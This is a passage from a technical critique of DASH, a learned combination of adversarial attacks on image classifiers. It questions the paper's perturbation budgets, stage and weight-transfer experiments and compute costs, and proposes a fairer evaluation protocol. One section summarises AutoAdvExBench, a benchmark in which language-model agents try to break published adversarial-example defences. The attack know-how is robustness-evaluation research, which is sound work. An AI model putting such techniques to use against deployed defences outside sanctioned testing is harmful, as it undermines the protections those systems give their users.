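The problem affects DI-FGSM as well as AutoAttack. Nafi and colleagues give 7/255 as the budget for their ℓ∞ attacks, and at that size a single attack should do no better than AutoAttack does at 8/255. But DI-FGSM succeeds on 41.39% of the images against the Bartoldson model, almost twice the rate RobustBench implies for AutoAttack.

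The attacks may have run with a larger budget than 7/255, or the models may have received images in a different format from the one RobustBench uses, which can make a network less robust. The published results don't show which explanation is correct. In either case, the AutoAttack figures in the DASH paper aren't a reliable measure of AutoAttack's strength at the standard budget.

The same check suggests that most of DASH's changes exceed the standard budget. DASH breaks 97.62% of the images that the Bartoldson model classifies correctly. If all of these changes were within 8/255, the model's robust accuracy would be about 2%. RobustBench still listed its best known robust accuracy as 73.71% in April 2026, eight months after the first version of the DASH paper, and Nafi and colleagues don't claim to have lowered it. If the model performed as it does on RobustBench, roughly three-quarters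 of the attacked images needed a change larger than 8/255.

Comparing AutoAttack with DASH or CW would be difficult even if the settings matched, because AutoAttack uses the same budget for every image. Suppose one image needs a change of 0.01 per pixel and another needs 0.05. An attack with a fixed budget of 0.03 may use all of it on both images but succeed only on the first. An attack without a limit can change them by 0.01 and 0.05, succeeding on both with the same average change of 0.03. DASH's higher success rate and higher SSIM therefore don't show that it searches better than AutoAttack. One could test this by running AutoAttack at a series of budgets and keeping the smallest change that works for each image.

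### One stage or two

Nafi and colleagues varied the number of stages on the CIFAR-100 model by Cui and colleagues. The last column adds the largest ℓ∞ change that each version allows, excluding CW.

| Stages | Success, untransformed | Success, average | SSIM × 100 | LPIPS | Largest change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.85% | 51.88% | 98.48 | 0.0027 | 7/255 |
| 2 | 100.00% | 99.49% | 94.59 | 0.0115 | 14/255 |
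| 3 | 100.00% | 99.77% | 94.43 | 0.0139 | 21/255 |
| 4 | 100.00% | 99.86% | 93.22 | 0.0190 | 28/255 |
| 5 | 100.00% | 99.98% | 92.92 | 0.0209 | 35/255 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the second stage. Nafi and colleagues conclude that two stages are enough to escape poor local optima. But the second stage also doubles the allowed perturbation, so the jump from 51.88% to 99.49% could come from better search, the larger perturbation, or both.

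The visual measures suggest that the change did grow. From one stage to two, the loss of similarity, 1 − SSIM, rises from 0.015 to 0.054, a factor of 3.6. For small changes, this loss grows roughly with the square of the change. In the four-pixel patch (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) used earlier to illustrate SSIM, increasing the added pattern from 0.03 to 0.06 per pixel also multiplies 1 − SSIM by 3.6. LPIPS, which averages squared differences, rises by a factor of 4.3. Both increases are consistent with a change about twice as large, but this is only a rough estimate because smooth and busy areas of real images respond differently.

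Better search is unlikely to explain the whole 27-point rise in the success rate on untransformed images. PGD and BIM already compute a new gradient ten times within a single stage, so they can adjust their direction without a second stage. On adversarially trained models, attacks that search better within a fixed budget, such as AutoAttack, CAA and AutoAE, have mostly gained a few points or less.

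The one-stage result also shows how mixing can weaken an attack. CW alone breaks every image on this model, but one stage of DASH, which includes CW, breaks only 72.85%. Averaging shrinks CW's change, and on many images the other attacks don't make up for it within their limit of 7/255. The second stage starts from this partly changed image and can add enough change to break it.

Two further experiments could test whether the result comes from chaining the stages or from the larger perturbation. One would run two stages but project the result back to within 7/255 of the original image. The other would run a single stage with a limit of 14/255 for each attack. Chaining would explain the result if the first experiment still reached nearly 100%, and the larger perturbation would explain it if only the second did.

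Success on this model can hardly improve beyond two stages. Five stages raise the average by another 0.49 points and lower SSIM by 1.7. Using three stages, as in the released training example, lowers SSIM only slightly compared with two but raises LPIPS by about a fifth.

### Do the learned weights matter?

The main evidence that training the weights helps is a comparison with 100 sets of random weights. Nafi and colleagues found that the trained weights did better with and without the transformations. Over the course of training, success rates rose in every setting and SSIM improved almost steadily. The trained and random versions have the same number of stages and the same limits on each attack, so this comparison avoids the problem with the stage experiment. Since SSIM improved along with success, training didn't simply make the perturbation larger.

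It is less clear how far training moved the weights. The first version gives a learning rate of 0.001, while the code example that Nafi and colleagues later released uses 0.01. At the lower rate, with one batch per epoch and equal starting weights, an attack's share of the weight would rise only from 9.1% to 10.9%, even if it gained at every update while the others lost. That seems too little to explain the improvement in the plots, so training probably used many batches per epoch or the higher learning rate.

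There are only 33 weights to learn, so overfitting to the training images is not a serious concern. But the random sets of weights are a weak comparison because they are all fairly close to a plain average. Beating them doesn't show that gradient descent finds better weights than a simpler method, such as testing 100 very uneven mixtures and keeping the best.

The experiment with different pools of base attacks raises some doubt about this. Nafi and colleagues got the following success rates on the CIFAR-100 model by Cui and colleagues.

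| Base attacks | Untransformed | Combination | NRP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, MI-FGSM, CW | 99.90% | 95.90% | 97.36% | 98.16% |
| FGSM, NI-FGSM, DI-FGSM, CW, None | 99.41% | 93.16% | 94.73% | 96.29% |
| All except FAB, without None | 97.75% | 92.77% | 94.82% | 95.43% |
| FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM, TI-FGSM, PI-FGSM++, CW, None | 100.00% | 99.51% | 99.71% | 99.82% |
| All ten, None | 100.00% | 99.32% | 99.61% | 99.77% |

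The pool in the third row includes all three attacks from the first row and six more. DASH could have nearly copied the smaller mixture by giving the extra attacks almost no weight, yet its average success rate was 2.7 points lower with the larger pool. Training may have traded some success for visual quality, since SSIM rose from 90.75 to 92.35. But LPIPS did not improve, and training may also have failed to find the best weights for the larger pool.

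DASH doesn't need a large pool of attacks. Six attacks with None do as well as all ten with None, and three attacks reach 98.16%. Even the weakest pool reaches 94.82% after NRP, compared with 57.71% for CW alone, so how well the attack survives transformations depends little on which gradient attacks accompany CW.

All five pools include CW, so the experiment can't show how well DASH would do without it. That would be worth testing, because CW is the only base attack with no hard limit on perturbation size, and it already breaks every untransformed image on this model. If DASH did as well without CW, the signed-gradient attacks and their accumulated budget would be enough to explain its success, whereas a sharp drop would mean that its success depends more on CW, the strongest attack in the pool.

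The choice of visual measure in the meta-loss hardly affects the success rate. Replacing SSIM with LPIPS raised the average from 99.77% to 99.84%, and Nafi and colleagues describe the two versions' results as similar. SSIM fell by about two points, so the LPIPS version may have allowed a larger change to the image. Most variants with at least two stages come so close to 100% on this model that it is hard to compare them by success rate. The Bartoldson model, where the full version of DASH averages 97.20%, would be a somewhat harder test.

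## Whether a learned combination can replace an attack designed for each defence

In the abstract of the first version of the DASH paper, from August 2025, Nafi and colleagues presented DASH as a baseline for evaluating robustness "without requiring handcrafted adaptive attacks for each new defense". They left that phrase out of the published abstract, but still wrote that DASH "generalizes well to unseen defenses".

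The DASH paper uses the term "unseen" for two things: an adversarially trained model other than the one on which DASH learned its weights, and a transformation, such as JPEG compression, applied to the finished adversarial images. Neither is a new kind of defence that an attacker has to study first.

### Reusing the weights on another model

Nafi and colleagues used the weights that DASH had learned on each of their seven models to attack the other six, which gives 42 source-target pairs. The base attacks still compute their gradients on the model under attack, so only the weights carry over. The table shows success rates averaged over untransformed images and the four post-processing defences. If two borrowed sets of weights tie for best, the last column gives the higher SSIM.

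| Model under attack | Success, own weights | Success, best borrowed weights | Success, worst borrowed weights | SSIM × 100, own weights | SSIM × 100, best borrowed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Cui | 99.77% | 99.80% | 96.85% | 94.43 | 94.45 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang | 99.67% | 99.75% | 96.84% | 94.73 | 94.71 |
| CIFAR-100, Addepalli | 99.22% | 99.77% | 97.04% | 95.05 | 94.13 |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson | 97.20% | 99.90% | 98.24% | 93.89 | 93.59 |
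| CIFAR-10, Cui | 99.61% | 99.88% | 97.22% | 93.21 | 93.06 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang | 98.71% | 99.88% | 97.12% | 92.91 | 92.90 |
| ImageNet, Salman | 96.98% | 99.55% | 96.18% | 96.52 | 95.84 |

Borrowed weights work almost as well as a model's own, and often better. They gave the higher success rate in 24 of the 42 combinations, and every model had at least one borrowed set that beat its own. The weights even transfer between CIFAR images (32 pixels wide) and ImageNet images (224 pixels wide).

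This supports using DASH with fixed weights. Someone with a new adversarially trained model can load one of the released sets of weights instead of training their own. But it also suggests that fitting the weights to each model adds little. Learning them on some model still seems to help, since the trained weights beat random ones.

DASH's meta-loss rewards visual similarity as well as attack success. On three models (Addepalli, Bartoldson and Salman), the weights learned on the model itself gave the highest SSIM, so training may have given up some success to make the changes less visible. This can't explain the result on Wang's CIFAR-10 model, where weights learned on Cui's CIFAR-10 model reached 99.63% success with an SSIM of 93.06, better on both measures than the weights learned on Wang's model.

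The labels for the training model and the tested model may be swapped. A hard model should be hard to attack with any weights, but weights from the CIFAR-100 models succeed on more than 99.8% of images against Bartoldson's model, the second hardest in the main experiment, while weights from Bartoldson's model succeed on 96% to 97% whichever model they attack. However, the SSIM figures fit the printed labels better, because they depend mostly on the dataset under attack. If the labels are swapped, borrowed weights still beat the model's own in 24 of the 42 combinations, and every model still has a borrowed set that beats its own.

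The high success rates also leave little room for differences between sets of weights. A fixed budget, such as 8/255, would leave more room. At that budget, AutoAttack breaks only about a fifth of the images that Bartoldson's model classifies correctly, so a set of weights that suits this model could have a clearly higher success rate than other sets.

The seven models Nafi and colleagues list are all adversarially trained residual networks, six WideResNets and one ResNet-18. None of them rejects suspicious images, adds randomness or cleans up the image before classifying it. A3 made its largest gains over AutoAttack on defences that do any of these things or mask their gradients, so the weight-transfer experiment leaves out the defences for which researchers most need an adaptive attack.

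### Reusing the adversarial images

Nafi and colleagues also tested how well finished adversarial images transfer between three of their CIFAR-100 models. The table shows the average success rate on the two models other than the surrogate.

| Surrogate | DASH | DiffAttack | AdvAD | AutoAttack | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui | 84.62% | 74.74% | 73.27% | 65.12% | 53.94% |
| Wang | 87.59% | 75.04% | 72.61% | 64.12% | 54.76% |
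| Addepalli | 63.30% | 63.37% | 64.70% | 53.11% | 37.53% |

DASH leads by 10 to 13 points when the surrogate is Cui's or Wang's model. With Addepalli's model it reaches only 63.30%, which is 1.4 points below AdvAD, but a gap that small could easily be chance with 1,000 images. Every attack transfers less well from Addepalli's model, but DASH loses the most, more than 21 points, while AdvAD loses about 8.

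Adversarial images transfer best between similar networks. Cui's model has the same architecture as Wang's, and 94.53% of the images DASH made using Wang's model also fool it. The rate falls to 80.64% on Addepalli's model, a deeper WideResNet, and to 73.20% on a vision transformer, a different type of network that Nafi and colleagues added in an extended test.

The attack may not have caused all of these errors. Cui's and Wang's models each misclassify more than a quarter of the clean CIFAR-100 test images, and they won't always misclassify the same ones. If Nafi and colleagues chose images that the surrogate classifies correctly, the target may get some of them wrong before any attack. The transfer table has no row for unattacked images, so it doesn't show how many. This affects all the attacks equally, so it matters more for the absolute rates than for the ranking.

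Transferred images can still help detect gradient masking in a new defence, as they did with thermometer encoding. For this check, the transferred images and those from a direct attack should have the same limit on the size of their changes. Otherwise the transferred ones may succeed only because they were changed more.

### Including a post-processing defence in the gradients

Nafi and colleagues apply the post-processing defences only to finished images. By their description, DASH does not account for these defences in its gradients or its meta-loss.

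This helps an attacker, because the same images work against several transformations, but it makes a failed attack hard to interpret as a measure of robustness. On Cui's CIFAR-100 model, AutoAttack succeeds much less often after the images pass through NRP, the purification network. This doesn't show that NRP protects the model, because AutoAttack wasn't adapted to it. DASH succeeds almost every time in the same setting, which shows that NRP gives almost no protection against changes of the size DASH makes. If DASH had failed too, it would still be unclear whether NRP protects the model.

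An adaptive version of DASH would treat the transformation and the model as a single classifier:

1. In the forward pass, it would apply the transformation T to the image and classify the result, so that the meta-loss depends on p_y(T(x_a)) instead of p_y(x_a).
2. Each base attack would attack this combined classifier.
3. In the backward pass, it would replace any part of T that has no useful gradient, as Athalye and colleagues do with BPDA.
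4. If T is random, each base attack would average its gradient over several runs.

None of this requires changing how DASH learns its weights. But someone has to choose the replacement in the third step, and the best choice depends on the transformation, as Yao and colleagues found with A3. Making this choice is part of the manual work that was supposed to be avoided, according to the first abstract.

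### What a weighted average cannot reach

Nafi and colleagues describe DASH as searching the convex hull of its base attacks' trajectories, the region that weighted averages can reach. This region can lie on the wrong side of the original image. For example, suppose a network defended by k-winners-take-all receives an image in which one pixel has the value 0.50. An attack that follows the slope on the current plateau might darken the pixel when only brightening it would cause an error.

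| Candidate | New value of the pixel |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.47 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.48 |
| CW | 0.49 |
| None | 0.50 |

Every weighted average lies between 0.47 and 0.50, so no set of weights can brighten the pixel. At best, training puts nearly all the weight on None. A second stage starts from a different image and may get a better gradient, but only by chance. The attack that broke this defence averaged the gradient over a much wider region, and none of DASH's base attacks does this.

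Researchers could add an attack designed for a particular defence to the pool, since DASH accepts any base attack that returns an image. But they would have to know which attack the defence requires, or include so many that one of them happens to work.

An adversarial image also fails if a detector rejects it, but DASH's meta-loss measures only the model's confidence and the visible change. Suppose one mixture lowers p_y to 0.05 but the detector rejects it, and another lowers p_y to 0.20 and passes. With the same SSIM, the rejected mixture's meta-loss is lower by 1.3 × 0.15, or about 0.2, so training moves the weights towards it. To prevent this, someone would have to add a differentiable term for the detector to the meta-loss.

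Nafi and colleagues suggest that future versions could learn the settings of the base attacks, combine the attacks in a more advanced way, or arrange the stages differently. Learning the settings would cover some of what human experts do, since Tramèr and colleagues broke several of the thirteen defences they studied partly by using larger steps or more iterations. These extensions still wouldn't replace a misleading gradient or add a missing objective.

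### AutoAdvExBench: agents that write their own attacks

A language-model agent is a language model that can read files, run code and decide what to do next from the results. It can write a new loss, change the backward pass or try a different algorithm. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such agents can break published defences without human help.

Carlini and colleagues collected the defences by using automatic filters to narrow 612,495 research papers down to 1,652 that might describe one. From these, they picked 211 by hand that came with code and differed enough from each other. Most of the code still didn't run after a few hours of work, usually because it depended on outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness.

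They left out most variants of adversarial training, because an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. DASH's test set contains only such variants. By this reasoning, testing on its seven models is close to testing on one defence seven times, which would also explain why the weights transfer so well.

The agent receives the defence's code, a working version of its forward pass, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, which is an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It may use any method, but the images it returns must stay within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its clean accuracy.

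This threshold means that even a perfect agent might not score 100%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3%, so an attack would have to push its accuracy below half of that, 43.65%, to break it. PGD works well against the network but leaves its accuracy at 45.8%, so the network wouldn't count as broken.

Carlini and colleagues split the task into four steps, each building on the one before. The table shows how far an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet got with the 51 real-world defences.

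| Step | Defences on which the agent succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the defence and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find adversarial examples with FGSM | 13 |
| Break it with an iterative attack such as PGD | 11 |

Many attempts failed before the agent had a gradient to work with. Some defences process the image with ordinary Python code that is hard to turn into operations the attack can use. Others contain a step without a useful derivative, so the agent has to invent a replacement. In one case its replacement returned the sum of the pixels, which gives no information about which way to change them. When a gradient existed but was misleading, the agent never correctly identified a fix.

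Other failures had little to do with adversarial attacks. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Giving an agent a published paper that explained how to break the defence didn't significantly improve its success rate, because these agents were often stuck on the code.

DASH would face some of the same obstacles. All ten of its white-box base attacks need gradients, and the agent could make only 22 of the 51 defences differentiable. For the rest, someone would have to write a usable backward pass before DASH could learn weights. This makes AutoAdvExBench a much harder test of the replacement claim than another set of models from RobustBench. A useful experiment would be to run DASH with its released weights on the differentiable defences, within the benchmark's budget,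 and count how many it breaks.

In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real-world defences. In the version published that July, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 breaks 30% of them and a combination of several agents breaks 37%. On the simplified defences, Claude Opus 4 breaks 79% and the combination breaks 87%. Different agents evidently break different defences, much as different attacks break different images.

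Language models have become much more capable since then, so current agents can probably break more defences. The benchmark's public log page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no attack model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A newer model's score could be a weaker measure of its ability to break a new defence, because researchers have already published attacks on several of the benchmark's defences and the model may have learned those attacks in training.

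### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Even on ordinary adversarially trained models, a learned combination should do better than its base attacks would with the same amount of computation. *AttackBench* (2024), by Cinà and colleagues, addresses the problem of comparing gradient-based attacks fairly. New attacks usually beat older ones in the papers that introduce them, but these papers differ in their experimental set-ups, settings and the number of forward and backward passes they allow each attack. Cinà and colleagues argue that these differences make the results too optimistic and can unfairly favour one attack.

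AttackBench compared more than 100 implementations of attacks, in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Very few outperformed all the others. It also found implementation problems that kept many attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all. A base attack can therefore look weak because of a fault in its code, and a combination that makes up for the fault will look better than it should. This may be true of the CW function in torchattacks, which ignores its confidence margin.

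DASH also uses more computation per image than CW. A single run of CW takes 100 gradient steps. Four of DASH's ten base attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW) together take 121 per stage, or 363 over three stages, and the other six add more computation.

The running times on Cui's CIFAR-100 model show a similar difference.

| Attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| CW | 0.11 |
| AutoAttack | 0.33 |
| AdvAD | 0.51 |
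| DASH | 0.96 |
| DiffPGD | 4.21 |
| DiffAttack | 12.44 |

DASH takes almost nine times as long as CW and three times as long as AutoAttack, though it is much faster than the two attacks that rely on a diffusion model. In the time DASH takes, CW could run eight times with different settings, including larger confidence margins.

Learning the weights takes extra time. If each of the 100 epochs uses one batch of 64 images, training involves attacking 6,400 images, which takes at least 1.7 hours at 0.96 seconds each. Using borrowed weights avoids this extra time. A fair comparison should therefore list the training time separately and include whether the user has to repeat the training for each model.

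### A protocol for testing a learned combination

The following protocol is an original proposal, not a published standard. It is meant to separate the effect of learned weights from the effects of a larger change, more computation or a better pool of attacks.

1. **Project to the original budget.** After every stage, bring the image back to within the budget around the original image, as CAA does.
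2. **Learn on separate images.** Choose the weights, the base attacks and the number of stages on images outside the test set. Picking the best of many versions on the test images would inflate the result.
3. **Keep every success.** Check each base attack's output at each stage, after projection, as well as the mixture. Count the image as broken if any of them fools the model.
4. **Match the computation.** Give the base attacks the same number of forward and backward passes as the combination, for example through restarts or extra iterations.
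5. **Add controls for the weights.** Run the same stages with equal weights, with very uneven random weights and with weights learned on another model.
6. **Try an adaptive attack.** Study how the defence works, and design an attack for it even if the combination did well.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test images correctly. One attack breaks 400 of them. Another breaks 390, including 30 that the first doesn't, so running both and keeping every success breaks 430. A learned mixture of the two that breaks 420 images would beat either attack alone but do worse than running both.

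The mixture can still be useful if it breaks images that neither attack breaks. For example, 410 of the 420 images it breaks might be among the 430, and the other ten might be new. The next table adds invented results for the two most important controls.

| What runs | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First attack | 400 | 60.0% |
| Second attack | 390 | 61.0% |
| Learned mixture alone | 420 | 58.0% |
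| Both attacks | 430 | 57.0% |
| Both attacks, with restarts to match the computation | 436 | 56.4% |
| Both attacks and an equal-weight mixture | 438 | 56.2% |
| Both attacks and the learned mixture | 440 | 56.0% |

The full combination seems to gain four percentage points over the first attack alone, three of them from adding the second attack. The learned mixture succeeds on ten additional images. Restarts would have gained six of these and equal weights would have gained eight, so the learned weights account for only two.

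A lead of two images is too small to show that learning the weights helped. Suppose the learned mixture breaks five images that the equal-weight version misses, and the equal-weight version breaks three that the learned one misses. If the two were equally good, these eight images would be like eight coin tosses, which split at least as unevenly as five to three about 73% of the time. A larger test set or several training runs would show whether the difference is real.

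Even a reliable gain would only lower an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. For the sixth step, the evaluator should run the whole defence in the forward pass, look for signs of gradient masking, and choose a loss that reflects every condition an adversarial image must meet. If the resulting attack breaks 700 images, including all 440 from before, the upper bound falls from 56% to 30%. The evaluator can then add this attack to the pool and relearn the weights to see whether mixing it with the others breaks any of the remaining 300.
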